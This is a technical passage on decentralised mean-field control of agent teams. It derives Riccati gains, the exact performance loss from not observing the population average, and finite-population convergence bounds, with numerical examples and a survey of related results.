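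$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big[Q(\tilde{x}_t^i)^2 + R(\tilde{u}_t^i)^2\big] + (Q+P_x)\bar{x}_t^2 + (R+P_u)\bar{u}_t^2.$$

The original problem has now become n identical problems for the deviations and one for the average. The only remaining link is that the action deviations must add up to zero. Solving the n problems separately satisfies this condition because the solution multiplies every state deviation by the same gain, and the state deviations add up to zero.

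### The two Riccati equations

Each of the smaller problems has one state, one action and a quadratic cost, so dynamic programming solves it with a formula. Suppose that the lowest future cost from the next step onward is $M_{t+1}$ times the square of the next deviation. Leaving out noise for the moment, the best action now minimises

$$Q\tilde{x}^2 + R\tilde{u}^2 + M_{t+1}(A\tilde{x} + B\tilde{u})^2.$$

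Setting the derivative with respect to $\tilde{u}$ to zero gives $\tilde{u} = L_t\tilde{x}$, with the gain

$$L_t = -\frac{AB M_{t+1}}{R + B^2 M_{t+1}}.$$

Substituting this action back into the cost gives another multiple of $\tilde{x}^2$, and the multiplier is

$$M_t = Q + A^2 M_{t+1} - \frac{A^2B^2M_{t+1}^2}{R + B^2M_{t+1}}, \qquad M_T = Q.$$

This is the Riccati equation for the deviations. For vectors, it has the same form with matrix products:

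$$M_t = Q + A^\top M_{t+1}A - A^\top M_{t+1}B\,(R + B^\top M_{t+1}B)^{-1}B^\top M_{t+1}A.$$

The Riccati equation for the average is the same, except that A + D replaces A, B + E replaces B, $Q + P_x$ replaces Q, and $R + P_u$ replaces R. Its solution is $\bar{M}_t$, and the corresponding gain is $\bar{L}_t$.

In the example, both equations take the form $M_t = q + M_{t+1}/(1 + M_{t+1})$, with q = 1 for the deviations and q = 5 for the average. Working backwards from the end gives these values:

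| Steps before the end | M, deviations | Gain on deviations | M, average | Gain on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | 5 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 5.833 | −0.833 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.6 | 5.854 | −0.854 |
| 3 | 1.615 | −0.615 | 5.854 | −0.854 |
| Limit | 1.618 | −0.618 | 5.854 | −0.854 |

The values settle within a few steps, so their limits are enough for a long-run problem. The limit for the deviations solves $M^2 = M + 1$, which gives the golden ratio, and the limit for the average solves $\bar{M}^2 = 5\bar{M} + 5$. In each step, the best response removes about 62 percent of an agent's deviation and 85 percent of the average.

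For K groups of agents, Arabneydi and Mahajan solve K + 1 Riccati equations, one for the deviations within each group and one for all the group averages together. Each agent has to solve only two of them. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of agents, n, whereas treating the states of all agents as one long vector would require solving a Riccati equation whose matrices grow with n.

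### Certainty equivalence

Noise adds to the cost without changing the best action. If the next state is $Ax + Bu + w$, and w has mean zero, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[M(Ax + Bu + w)^2\big] = M(Ax + Bu)^2 + M\,\mathrm{Var}(w).$$

The last term does not depend on u, so the agents can compute their gains as if there were no noise. Control engineers call this certainty equivalence.

The calculation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so the noise need not be Gaussian. In the example, it could equal $s$ or $-s$ with equal probability, or it could be zero 99 percent of the time and otherwise $10s$ or $-10s$ with equal probability. Both distributions have variance $s^2$ and give the same gains and expected costs. But the noise must be independent over time, since otherwise the agents could use past noise to predict future noise.

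*Team-Optimal Solution of Finite Number of Mean-Field Coupled LQG Subsystems* (Arabneydi and Mahajan, 2020) covers a related case in which each agent observes the average exactly but its own state only with Gaussian noise. The gains stay the same, and each agent applies them to an estimate of its state from a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with the latest measurement. A third Riccati equation describes the accuracy of this estimate.

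Certainty equivalence fails when the team's objective also includes risk. *Deep Structured Teams with Linear Quadratic Model* (Arabneydi and Aghdam, 2019) studies the cost $\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda J}]$, where J is the random total cost. For small λ, this is approximately the mean of J plus λ/2 times its variance. Actions affect how much the noise contributes to that variance, so the optimal gains depend on the size of the noise and the number of agents. As the population grows, J becomes more predictable and the gains approach those of the risk-neutral problem.

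### Acting with and without the average

Adding the solutions for the deviation and the average gives the best action with sharing:

$$u_t^i = L_t(x_t^i - \bar{x}_t) + \bar{L}_t\bar{x}_t.$$

Arabneydi and Mahajan prove that this is optimal by considering a central controller that observes every agent's state. Such a controller can do at least as well as the team, but its best solution is the formula above, which each agent can apply using only its own state and the average. The team therefore achieves the lowest cost possible with full information, and sharing more than the average would not reduce it.

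This result is unusual for decentralised control. Sharing the average avoids two problems that arise in other examples. In one, published by Hans Witsenhausen in 1968, the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, but a nonlinear strategy outperforms every linear one because the decision makers have different information. In the other, by Peter Whittle and J. Rudge, even the best linear strategy may require unlimited memory.

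The formula also extends to targets other than zero. Arabneydi and Mahajan simulate 140 space heaters in groups of 40 and 100, whose users want different temperatures that average about 20 degrees. A grid operator asks for an overall average of 21 degrees for 100 steps and then 19 degrees for the next 100. Each heater's action includes two extra terms, one based on its own target and one on the common targets. The heaters compute these terms backwards from the final step, as they do the gains. In a similar simulation in the 2020 paper, the individual temperatures shift around their starting values so that the average approaches the requested level, but does not quite reach it because moving the average makes individual users less comfortable. Both strategies use the observed average, so these simulations do not test the mean-field estimate.

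Without sharing, the agents replace $\bar{x}_t$ with the mean-field estimate $m_t$, which starts at the expected initial state and follows

$$m_{t+1} = \big(A + D + (B+E)\bar{L}_t\big)m_t.$$

Their actions are

$$u_t^i = L_t(x_t^i - m_t) + \bar{L}_t m_t.$$

If the initial states in the example had mean 10 instead of zero, the estimate would go from 10 to 1.46, then to 0.21 and 0.03. An agent with an initial state of 12 would respond to its estimated deviation of 2 with −1.24 and to the estimated average of 10 with −8.54, for a total action of −9.78. When the mean is zero, the estimate stays at zero and each agent's action is −0.618 times its own state.

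This strategy uses the correct gain for the predictable part of the average but the wrong gain for the unpredictable part. If noise raises the average from 0 to 1, agents who observe the increase lower the average by 0.854 on the next step, leaving 0.146. Agents who do not observe it mistake the increase for individual deviations and lower the average by only 0.618, leaving 0.382.

### The exact loss

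The estimate does not affect the deviations. Every agent uses the same $m_t$, so it cancels when we subtract the average action from an individual one, and each deviation follows the same path as it would with sharing. The performance gap therefore comes entirely from the average.

To measure it, let $N_t$ be the future cost of an unobserved error of 1 in the average, not counting later noise. The agents respond to this error with the gain for deviations, so

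$$N_t = \big(A + D + (B+E)L_t\big)^2 N_{t+1} + (Q+P_x) + (R+P_u)L_t^2, \qquad N_T = Q + P_x.$$

This is a Lyapunov equation. It adds up future costs under a given gain, whereas a Riccati equation also finds the best gain. If the agents could observe the error, its future cost would be $\bar{M}_t$. The loss is the difference between these two costs, multiplied by the variance of each error that enters the average:

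$$\hat{J} - J^* = (N_1 - \bar{M}_1)\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}_1) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}(N_{t+1} - \bar{M}_{t+1})\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar{w}_t).$$

The left-hand side is the performance gap over T steps. The formula is exact for any number of agents. It is the no-sharing case of Theorem 2 in Arabneydi and Mahajan, which also covers teams that observe the averages of only some groups.

If noise is independent across agents, the variance of its average is at most a constant divided by n. The sum has T terms of this size, which gives the theorem's result that the loss is of order T/n. This also requires the multipliers $N_t$ to stay bounded as T grows, which coupling between the agents' dynamics can prevent. The rate is 1/n, rather than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as in the finite-state model, because the loss here depends on the square of the error in the average.

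According to *Uniform-in-time convergence and turnpike properties of linear-quadratic mean field control problems* (2026), Huang, Caines and Malhamé had already shown that the loss vanishes in the limit for teams with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, and others extended this to agents that differ from one another. Arabneydi and Mahajan note that the earlier result covered agents that do not affect one another's dynamics and gave a bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their own result allows such effects and gives the faster rate.

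In the example, the long-run multiplier N solves $N = 0.382^2 N + 5 + 0.618^2$, which gives 6.301. An error of 1 in the average therefore costs 6.301 if the agents do not observe it and 5.854 if they do. The difference is 0.447, or exactly $1/\sqrt{5}$, and the average receives new noise of variance $s^2/n$ at every step. The long-run loss per step is

$$\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{5}\,n} \approx 0.447\,\frac{s^2}{n}.$$

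A separate calculation confirms this. The unobserved average has a long-run variance of $s^2/n$ divided by $1 - 0.382^2$, or $1.171\,s^2/n$. When the average is $y$, the agents' average action is off by $0.236y$, where 0.236 is the difference between the two gains. This error raises the total cost by $1 + \bar{M} = 6.854$ times its square, because it affects both the current cost of acting and future costs. Multiplying 6.854 by $0.236^2$ and 1.171 gives 0.447 again.

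With sharing, the deviations contribute $1.618\,(1 - 1/n)\,s^2$ to the long-run cost and the average contributes $5.854\,s^2/n$, for a total of

$$\Big(1.618 + \frac{4.236}{n}\Big)s^2.$$

At n = 100, this is $1.660\,s^2$ per step, and the loss is 0.27 percent of it.

If the initial states have variance $s^2$, the formula gives a total loss of $4.37\,s^2/n$ for a horizon of 10 steps and $44.6\,s^2/n$ for 100, so each additional step adds about $0.447\,s^2/n$. Noise that arrives just before the end causes no loss, since even informed agents have no time to respond.

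The loss depends on how much the two gains differ. Without the term $4\bar{x}^2$, both gains would be −0.618 and observing the average would be useless. If the weight were 40 instead of 4, the loss would be $6.47\,s^2/n$, about 14 times larger. At n = 100, that is 3.2 percent of the optimal cost. A hundred agents are therefore enough for a good approximation in the original example but may be too few if the average has a much larger weight in the cost.

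### What each assumption does

The results with and without sharing need different assumptions. With sharing, the initial states and the noises at different times must be independent of one another, with mean zero and finite variance. A nonzero mean only changes the starting point of the estimate. Different agents' noises may be correlated, because the agents observe the average and can respond to any change in it.

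The costs must be convex, which requires R and $R + P_u$ to be positive and Q and $Q + P_x$ to be nonnegative. The weights $P_x$ and $P_u$ can be negative within these limits. If $R + P_u$ were negative, the agents could reduce the immediate cost without limit by all taking the same increasingly large action.

For the loss to shrink as 1/n, the initial states and noises must also be independent across agents, with variances below a common bound. The exact formula still holds if they are correlated across agents, but the variance of the average noise may stop falling as the number of agents grows. When the agents observe the averages of some groups, the exact formula also requires the initial states in those groups to be independent of the states in the unobserved groups. Otherwise the observed averages would contain information about the unobserved ones that the estimate does not use.

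Finally, the coefficients and variance bounds must not depend on n. This condition can fail if the cost depends on a total instead of an average. Suppose the last term in the example were p times the squared total of all states, divided by n. This equals $pn\bar{x}^2$, so the weight on the squared average grows as fast as the variance of the average shrinks. As n grows, the loss then approaches about $0.17\,p\,s^2$ per step instead of zero.

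When the coefficients don't depend on n, the gains don't either, so the agents can compute the gains without knowing how many other agents there are. Arabneydi and Mahajan point out that agents can then join or leave while the system runs, as electric cars do when drivers plug them in or unplug them.

Over an infinite horizon, both Riccati equations must also have stable solutions. The standard conditions are that the actions can control any part of the state that would otherwise grow, and that such growth always increases the cost. Both conditions hold in the example.

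### How much of the loss is avoidable

Some of the performance gap is unavoidable unless the agents observe the average. The rest arises because the mean-field strategy doesn't use an agent's own state, which is part of the average, to estimate that average. *Decentralized Strategies for Finite Population LQG Social Control* (2026) warns that strategies designed for the infinite limit can lose performance in finite populations, and cites work on exact solutions for finite teams.

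In the example, we can find the best strategy without sharing. Since the agents do not affect one another's dynamics, the other agents' states are independent of agent $i$'s state and have mean zero. The part of the expected cost that depends on the agent's own state in a step is

$$\frac{1}{n}(x^i)^2 + 4\Big(\frac{x^i}{n}\Big)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{4}{n}\Big)(x^i)^2.$$

The agent should therefore solve its own Riccati equation with Q = 1 + 4/n instead of 1. The resulting gain is −0.675 for 10 agents and −0.625 for 100, compared with −0.618 as n goes to infinity.

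If all agents use this gain, none can improve the result alone. That also makes it the best joint choice, because the cost is a smooth convex function of the actions. (The earlier example in which two agents get stuck at 7 has a convex cost too, but it is not smooth where their numbers are equal.) The table compares the long-run costs per step, in units of $s^2$:

| n | Sharing | Best strategy without sharing | Mean-field strategy | Performance gap |
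|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.7361 | 3.7913 | 3.9597 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 2.0416 | 2.0748 | 2.0864 | 2.2% |
| 100 | 1.6604 | 1.6647 | 1.6649 | 0.27% |
| 1,000 | 1.6223 | 1.6227 | 1.6227 | 0.03% |

Two agents can avoid about three quarters of the gap without communicating, ten can avoid about a quarter, and a hundred can avoid only 3 percent. The avoidable part shrinks in proportion to $1/n^2$, faster than the gap. Adjusting the gain for the number of agents is therefore worthwhile for small teams, but large teams would need to observe the average to do noticeably better.

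### Several weighted averages

For deep structured teams, whose agents can interact through several weighted averages, Arabneydi and Aghdam give agent $i$ a weight $\alpha^{i,j}$ in the j-th average:

$$\bar{x}_t^j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha^{i,j}x_t^i, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \alpha^{i,j}\alpha^{i,k} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } j = k\\ 0 & \text{if } j \neq k.\end{cases}$$

The second condition makes the weight vectors orthonormal, meaning they all have the same standard length and are perpendicular to each other. For example, the first average could give every agent a weight of 1, and the second could give half the agents a weight of 1 and the other half −1. The first is then the ordinary average, and the second is half the difference between the averages of the two halves.

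The change of variables now subtracts all the weighted averages:

$$\tilde{x}_t^i = x_t^i - \sum_j \alpha^{i,j}\bar{x}_t^j.$$

In the example with two halves, this leaves an agent's deviation from the average of its own half. Orthonormality removes the products of deviations and averages from the cost, as the fact that the deviations sum to zero did before. Arabneydi and Aghdam call this step a gauge transformation, a term from physics for a change of variables that preserves a system's structure.

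One Riccati equation still covers the deviations, and another covers all the averages together. Its size depends on the number of averages but not on the number of agents. If each average affects only its own dynamics and its own part of the cost, the second equation splits into a separate one for each average. With z averages, the best action with sharing in that case is

$$u_t^i = Lx_t^i + \sum_{j=1}^{z}\alpha^{i,j}(\bar{L}^j - L)\bar{x}_t^j,$$

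where $\bar{L}^j$ is the gain for the j-th average. Without sharing, the agents replace each $\bar{x}_t^j$ with its own mean-field estimate.

An agent's weight therefore determines both how much it contributes to an average and how strongly it responds to that average. In the power-grid example of Arabneydi and colleagues, the weights range from $\sqrt{0.5}$ to $\sqrt{2.5}$, so the most influential of the ten users adjusts its consumption 2.2 times as much as the least influential when the weighted average changes.

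Real interactions are rarely specified as a few averages. If a symmetric matrix describes who affects whom, its eigenvectors (the vectors that the matrix only scales) provide orthonormal weights for up to as many averages as there are agents. Arabneydi and Aghdam suggest keeping only the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Each additional average makes the model more accurate but enlarges the Riccati equation, and if the averages are not shared, the agents must also estimate it.

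## Bounding the performance gap at a given population size

When dynamics are linear and costs quadratic, a formula gives the exact loss from not observing the average. For models with finitely many states, Arabneydi and Aghdam prove that the loss is at most a constant divided by $\sqrt{n}$. The bound guarantees that the loss vanishes in large populations, but it is usually far too large to be a useful estimate of the loss at a particular n. The true loss sometimes shrinks at exactly this rate and sometimes much faster, depending mostly on how close the estimate lies to a point where the best law changes.

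### Three costs

Any statement about accuracy compares two of three costs. The first is $\hat V_1(m_1)$, the cost predicted from the infinite model. The second is $\hat J_n$, the expected cost when n agents follow the mean-field strategy, and it usually differs from the prediction. The third is $J_n^*$, the lowest cost the same n agents could achieve if they observed the aggregate. The performance gap is $\hat J_n - J_n^*$, which Arabneydi and Aghdam call the price of information.

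The two-step service example, with a constant capacity of 0.7 and an expected initial share of 0.8, shows how different these comparisons can be. Including the first penalty of 0.15, the infinite model predicts a total cost of 1.421. With n users, the share fluctuates, and its variance is 0.16/n in step 1 and 0.744 × 0.256/n in step 2. The cost is quadratic in the share, with coefficients of 15 and 15.3, so the true expected cost is

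$$\hat J_n = 1.421 + \frac{15(0.160) + 15.3(0.190)}{n} = 1.421 + \frac{5.31}{n}.$$

The exact program gives the best cost with sharing:

| Users | Predicted cost | Mean-field strategy | Best with sharing | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.421 | 1.686 | 1.683 | 0.004 |
| 200 | 1.421 | 1.447 | 1.447 | below 0.000001 |

With 20 users, the predicted cost is too low by 0.266, about 70 times the performance gap. Nearly all of this error comes from fluctuations that would also affect a team that observed the share. Using the difference between the predicted and simulated costs to estimate the value of observing the share would therefore greatly overestimate it.

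### Proving the bound

The proof compares $\hat J_n$ and $J_n^*$ separately with the predicted cost. It assumes that the agents' initial states are independent and identically distributed, as are their noises, and that transition probabilities and costs are Lipschitz functions of the aggregate, meaning that a change in the aggregate changes them by at most a constant times its size. L is a Lipschitz constant for the next distribution $F(m,\gamma)$, and H is one for the cost of a step $\ell(m,\gamma)$, each valid for every local law γ. The distance $\|d-m\|$ between two distributions is, for now, the largest difference in any state's share.

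Consider a single step. Given the actual distribution $d_t$ and the law $\gamma_t$, the agents move independently, and the expected next distribution is exactly $F(d_t,\gamma_t)$. If agent i moves to state y with probability $p_i(y)$, the variances of the shares in all the states add up to

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_y p_i(y)\big(1-p_i(y)\big) \le \frac{1}{n}.$$

The expected distance is at most the square root of this sum, so

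$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d_{t+1} - F(d_t,\gamma_t)\| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n}.$$

Arabneydi and Aghdam instead derive this step from an identity that does not hold in general. The identity computes the next distribution from the frequencies of the states and the frequencies of the noises, ignoring which agent receives which noise. Suppose that one of two agents is in state 0 and the other in state 1, and that each independently switches with probability one half. The identity implies that one agent is always in each state afterwards, but both end up in the same state half the time. The theorem still holds because the direct calculation gives the same bound.

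Errors from earlier steps also carry over. If the agents follow a fixed plan, the triangle inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|d_{t+1} - m_{t+1}\| \le \frac{1}{\sqrt n} + L\,\mathbb{E}\,\|d_t - m_t\|.$$

The initial error is also at most $1/\sqrt n$, so the error at time t is at most $(1 + L + \dots + L^{t-1})/\sqrt n$. Multiplying this bound by H and summing over time steps bounds the difference between $\hat J_n$ and the prediction.

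A team that observes the aggregate does not follow a fixed plan, so $J_n^*$ needs a comparison of value functions. Working backwards from the last step, one shows that

$$|V_t(d) - \hat V_t(m)| \le a_t\|d-m\| + \frac{b_t}{\sqrt n}.$$

In the last step, the costs of any given law under d and under m differ by at most $H\|d-m\|$. The lowest costs then differ by no more than that, just as the cheapest items in two shops differ by at most one euro if every item's two prices do. This gives $a_T = H$ and $b_T = 0$. In an earlier step, the same law produces next distributions whose expected distance is at most $L\|d-m\| + 1/\sqrt n$. Applying the bound for the following step gives

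$$a_t = H + L\,a_{t+1}, \qquad b_t = a_{t+1} + b_{t+1}.$$

Since the initial distribution is off by at most $1/\sqrt n$ on average, $J_n^*$ differs from the prediction by at most $(a_1+b_1)/\sqrt n$. The sum for the fixed plan comes to the same amount. The triangle inequality then combines the two:

$$\hat J_n - J_n^* \le |\hat J_n - \hat V_1(m_1)| + |\hat V_1(m_1) - J_n^*| \le \frac{2(a_1+b_1)}{\sqrt n}.$$

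This argument compares costs one law at a time before minimising, so it does not require similar distributions to have similar best laws. In the two-step example, the best first law changes abruptly at a share of about 0.61, but the two laws have equal costs there, so the value function does not jump. Arabneydi and Aghdam contrast this with an earlier result by Sen, Huang and Malhamé, which required the strategy to be Lipschitz. That condition is hard to check before finding the strategy. It also excludes most problems with finitely many actions, because a deterministic strategy in such a problem can change only by jumping from one action to another.

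### How large the constants are

If L = 1, the recursion gives $a_1 = HT$ and $b_1 = HT(T-1)/2$, and their sum is

$$a_1 + b_1 = \frac{H\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For ten steps, this is 55H. It grows with the square of the horizon because each step adds a new error, and each error can affect all later costs. With discounting and no last step, the corresponding factor is

$$\frac{H}{(1-\beta)(1-\beta L)},$$

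provided that βL is below 1. At the service company's discount factor of 0.8, with L = 1 and 200 users, the factor is 25H. Dividing by $\sqrt{200}$ gives 1.8H for each of the two comparisons, or 3.5H for the gap.

In the full service problem, H is at least 24, because that is the slope of the penalty when the capacity is 0.8 and no user has a request. The bound on the gap is then about 85, whereas the lowest-cost constant law has a long-run cost of 0.75 per step, or a discounted total of 3.75. The company would need 144 million users for the bound to fall below 0.1. The theorem therefore proves convergence but gives almost no information about the gap at n = 200.

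Several steps of the proof loosen the bound. The penalty has a slope of 24 only in a situation that rarely occurs. Using the largest possible L in this example, 0.83 instead of 1, would reduce the factor from 25H to 15H. The triangle inequality can loosen the bound even more. In the two-step example with 20 users, $\hat J_n$ and $J_n^*$ both exceed the prediction by about 0.26. They differ by 0.004, but the triangle inequality adds the two errors and allows a gap of 0.53.

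When agents do not influence one another's transitions, L = 1 works for two or three states but can fail for four, if distance is measured as the largest difference in any state's share. Arabneydi and Aghdam use this distance but remark that L = 1 always works in this case, since no probability exceeds 1. For example, an even distribution over four states and one with shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 are 0.05 apart. If all agents in the first two states move to state 1 and all the others move to state 2, the distributions become (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.4), and the distance doubles to 0.1, so L must be at least 2. With L = 2 and β = 0.8, βL is 1.6, and the discounted theorem no longer applies.

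The remark becomes correct if distance is measured by total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, or equivalently the fraction of agents that would have to relocate to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, it is 0.1 both before and after the move. L = 1 holds in total variation for any number of states, because agents who match before the move can also match after it. The same H remains valid, since the largest difference never exceeds the total variation. However, the sampling error is larger, up to $\frac{1}{2}\sqrt{|\mathcal X|/n}$ for $|\mathcal X|$ states. This bound exceeds $1/\sqrt n$ when there are more than four states.

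When agents influence one another, L can exceed 1 in total variation as well. If a change in the aggregate alters each agent's transition probabilities by at most K times as much, then L is at most 1 + K. With a discount factor β of 0.8, keeping K below 0.25 therefore ensures that βL is below 1. If βL is 1 or more, the gap still goes to zero, because costs far in the future are heavily discounted and the error in any share is at most 1, but the rate may be slower than $1/\sqrt n$.

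Arabneydi and Aghdam point out that every polynomial satisfies the Lipschitz assumption on a bounded range, and that polynomials can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But a polynomial that closely follows a very steep function must also be steep, which may make H or L so large that the bound is meaningless for any realistic population.

### Kinks, curves and rates

Toss n fair coins and let d be the share of heads. The expected distance between d and 1/2 is about $0.4/\sqrt n$, whereas the expected squared distance is exactly 1/(4n). For 100 coins, these are 0.04 and 0.0025. A cost of $|d - 1/2|$ has a kink at the expected value, so deviations in both directions raise it in proportion to their size. If a cost h is smooth at the estimate m, then

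$$h(d) \approx h(m) + h'(m)(d-m) + \tfrac{1}{2}h''(m)(d-m)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero when the estimate equals the expected share. The remaining error is proportional to the variance, which is of order 1/n.

Smooth costs do not guarantee a performance gap of order 1/n, however, because choosing the cheapest law can create a kink. Suppose that n agents are each in state 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that d is the share in state 1. Each agent buys one item, either at the price d or at the price 1 − d. Both prices are linear in d. An informed team always buys at the lower price, so its expected cost is

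$$\tfrac{1}{2} - \mathbb{E}\,\big|d - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| \approx \tfrac{1}{2} - \frac{0.4}{\sqrt n}.$$

In the infinite model, both prices are 1/2. Agents who see only their own state can do slightly better than 1/2 by incurring a cost of 1 − d in state 1 and d in state 0. Their average cost is 2d(1 − d), which has an expected value of 1/2 − 1/(2n). The gap is therefore about $0.4/\sqrt n$ whichever law they use, and no proof can improve on the $1/\sqrt n$ rate without further assumptions. With 200 agents, the gap is 0.028, or 6 percent of the informed team's cost. The gap is large here even though the prediction is almost perfect, which is the reverse of the service example.

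This result depends on an exact tie between the prices. If the probability p of state 1 is below 1/2, the mean-field strategy is for everyone to pay d, and the informed team does better only when d happens to exceed 1/2. A normal approximation gives these gaps:

| Probability of state 1 | Gap with 200 agents | Gap with 800 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.014 |
| 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.00002 |
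| 0.40 | 0.00004 | below 0.000000001 |

Quadrupling the population halves the gap in the top row but divides it by about 100 in the middle one. When there are finitely many laws and the best one is unique at every step of the forecast, the gap shrinks exponentially with n. This is because the informed team uses the same laws as the uninformed one unless the aggregate strays a fixed distance from the forecast, which becomes exponentially less likely as n grows. This is why the gap in the service example nearly disappears between 20 and 200 users.

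If agents choose from a continuous range of actions, the best action usually changes gradually with the aggregate, so an error in estimating the aggregate causes a proportional error in the action. Near the optimum, the performance loss grows with the square of the action error, so the gap is of order 1/n, as it is with linear dynamics and a quadratic objective.

### Rates in the literature on mean-field control

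*Finite state N-agent and mean field control problems* (Cecchin, 2020) studies agents who move between finitely many states in continuous time, at rates they control. If the rates and costs are Lipschitz in the aggregate, the best cost for n informed agents differs from the infinite model's by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. Agents who apply the infinite model's optimal plan incur a loss of at most the same order. Neither bound requires convexity. The proof treats the equation for n agents as a finite-difference approximation to the infinite model's equation, with grid spacing 1/n.

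Cecchin also discusses a result by Vassili Kolokoltsov, who proved a rate of 1/n for smoother models in which the agents' controls depend on time but not on the aggregate. According to a remark in Cecchin's paper, the faster rate also applies to informed agents, because observing the aggregate does not lower the best cost for any finite n. The example with two prices contradicts this. Suppose that agents switch between the two states at rate 1 and pay their chosen price continuously, starting from an even split. All the functions in the model are smooth, and the infinite model predicts a price of 1/2 throughout. But the actual share soon moves away from 1/2 by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, and informed agents save that much by switching to the lower price. Kolokoltsov's rate therefore applies to agents who follow a timetable, and for informed agents Cecchin's $1/\sqrt n$ is the best possible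 rate. (Cecchin's proof uses the incorrect remark in one step, but that step also works for controls that react to the aggregate.)

Convexity can rule out such kinks. In *Approximately optimal distributed stochastic controls beyond the mean field setting*, Jackson and Lacker (2023) consider agents that each steer their own state, a real number or vector, under random noise. They show that, for smooth costs, the best cost when agents see only their own states is within order 1/n of the infinite model's cost, whether or not the costs are convex. Full information lowers that best cost by at most order 1/n, but the proof of this second bound needs convexity.

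Their bound on the value of information has an explicit form. If F is the running cost that depends on everyone's states and there is no such cost at the end, it is

$$C\,n\sum_{i<j}\sup\Big|\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\Big|^2.$$

Each term measures how much one agent's state changes the marginal cost of another's. If F is a smooth function of the average state, the derivative is of order $1/n^2$. There are about $n^2/2$ pairs, so the whole expression is of order $n \cdot n^2 \cdot n^{-4} = 1/n$.

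When the control cost is half the square of the control and the initial states are known, C is the fourth power of the horizon. For 200 agents that start at zero, run for one unit of time and have $F = \bar x^2/2$, the bound is 0.0025. The true gap, found by solving the problem exactly, is about 0.00016. The bound is therefore about 15 times too large, and it exceeds even the team's total cost of 0.0011. But it decreases at the correct rate, since both the bound and the true gap would be about ten times smaller with ten times as many agents.

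Without convexity, the rate depends on the initial distribution. *Sharp convergence rates for mean field control* (Cardaliaguet, Jackson and colleagues, 2023) shows that the best cost for n agents approaches the infinite model's at a rate of 1/n where the infinite model's value function is smooth, and that the rate over all initial distributions is generally slower. The smooth region is dense, so it contains points arbitrarily close to any kink. A population of realistic size can nonetheless start so close to a kink that its fluctuations reach across it, as with p = 0.45 and 200 agents in the table. *Optimal rate of convergence in the vanishing viscosity* (2025) helps explain this with an analogy in which a finite population corresponds to adding viscosity of strength 1/n to the infinite model's equation. Viscosity rounds off kinks over a width of order $1/\sqrt n$.

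When states are continuous and costs are only Lipschitz, convergence can be slower than in any finite-state model. *The optimal rate of convergence in mean field control* (Munoz, 2026) determines the best possible rates when costs are Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance, the average distance agents must be moved to turn one distribution into another. With states in three or more dimensions, the difference between the infinite model's cost and the best cost for n informed agents is of order $n^{-1/d}$, where d here is the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, halving the error takes eight times as many agents, because n points cover a volume only coarsely. In two dimensions, the rate is $\sqrt{\log n}/\sqrt n$.

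In one dimension, Munoz finds an exponent of 4/7, slightly better than the 1/2 for independent random draws, because informed agents can use their controls to space themselves more evenly than they would be by chance. Perfect spacing would give an exponent of 1, but maintaining it against the noise takes too much effort.

### Correcting the prediction for a finite population

When the model is smooth, a designer can calculate the leading error in the predicted cost instead of only bounding it. Nicolas Gast and Benny Van Houdt developed this idea into the refined mean-field approximation, which adds a term of order 1/n to the infinite model's prediction. For two local states and a fixed plan, the correction needs two extra numbers at each step. Write the expected share as $m_t + b_t/n$ and its variance as $S_t/n$. If F gives the next share and $v_t$ is the average variance of an agent's next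 state, expanding F around $m_t$ gives

$$b_{t+1} = F'(m_t)\,b_t + \tfrac{1}{2}F''(m_t)\,S_t, \qquad S_{t+1} = F'(m_t)^2 S_t + v_t,$$

and the expected value of a smooth cost h is approximately

$$h(m_t) + \frac{1}{n}\Big(h'(m_t)\,b_t + \tfrac{1}{2}h''(m_t)\,S_t\Big).$$

The number $b_t$ is necessary because fluctuations can shift the average. Suppose that every agent is in state 1 at the next step with probability $d^2$, and that the share $d$ starts at 0.8 on average. The infinite model predicts a next share of 0.64. The correction adds 0.16/n, which gives 0.648 for 20 agents, the exact expected value. In the service example, $b_t$ stays at zero because the dynamics are linear, and the correction is the 5.31/n calculated earlier. It is exact because the costs are quadratic.

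The correction can also help a designer choose a plan. In the example with two prices, all four laws cost 1/2 in the infinite model, and a designer might break the tie arbitrarily. The correction is −1/(2n) for the law by which agents in state 1 pay 1 − d and the others pay d, +1/(2n) for the opposite law, and zero for the two laws under which everyone pays the same price. A designer who includes it would choose the best law available without sharing. The correction does not capture the $0.4/\sqrt n$ that informed agents would save, because it describes the cost of a given plan and not the value of reacting to the aggregate.

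### What counts as the best strategy

The performance gap uses the best fair strategy as its benchmark, so it can be zero even when agents could do better by following different laws. In the earlier example, agents choose state 0 or 1 and aim for an even split. Suppose that 200 of them all start in state 0 and choose once. They already know the aggregate, so sharing it adds nothing and the performance gap is zero. The best common law is to choose each state with probability 1/2, which has an expected cost of 0.028. But if the agents are numbered, odd-numbered agents can choose 0 and even-numbered agents can choose 1. This strategy has zero cost and requires no communication while the system runs.

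The loss from treating all agents alike is $0.4/\sqrt n$ here, the same order as the theorem's bound on the loss from missing information. If the agents cannot randomise, every common law sends all of them to the same state, and the loss rises to 1/2 however many agents there are. A designer who can treat agents differently can avoid both losses by dividing them into two groups of 100 with separate laws.

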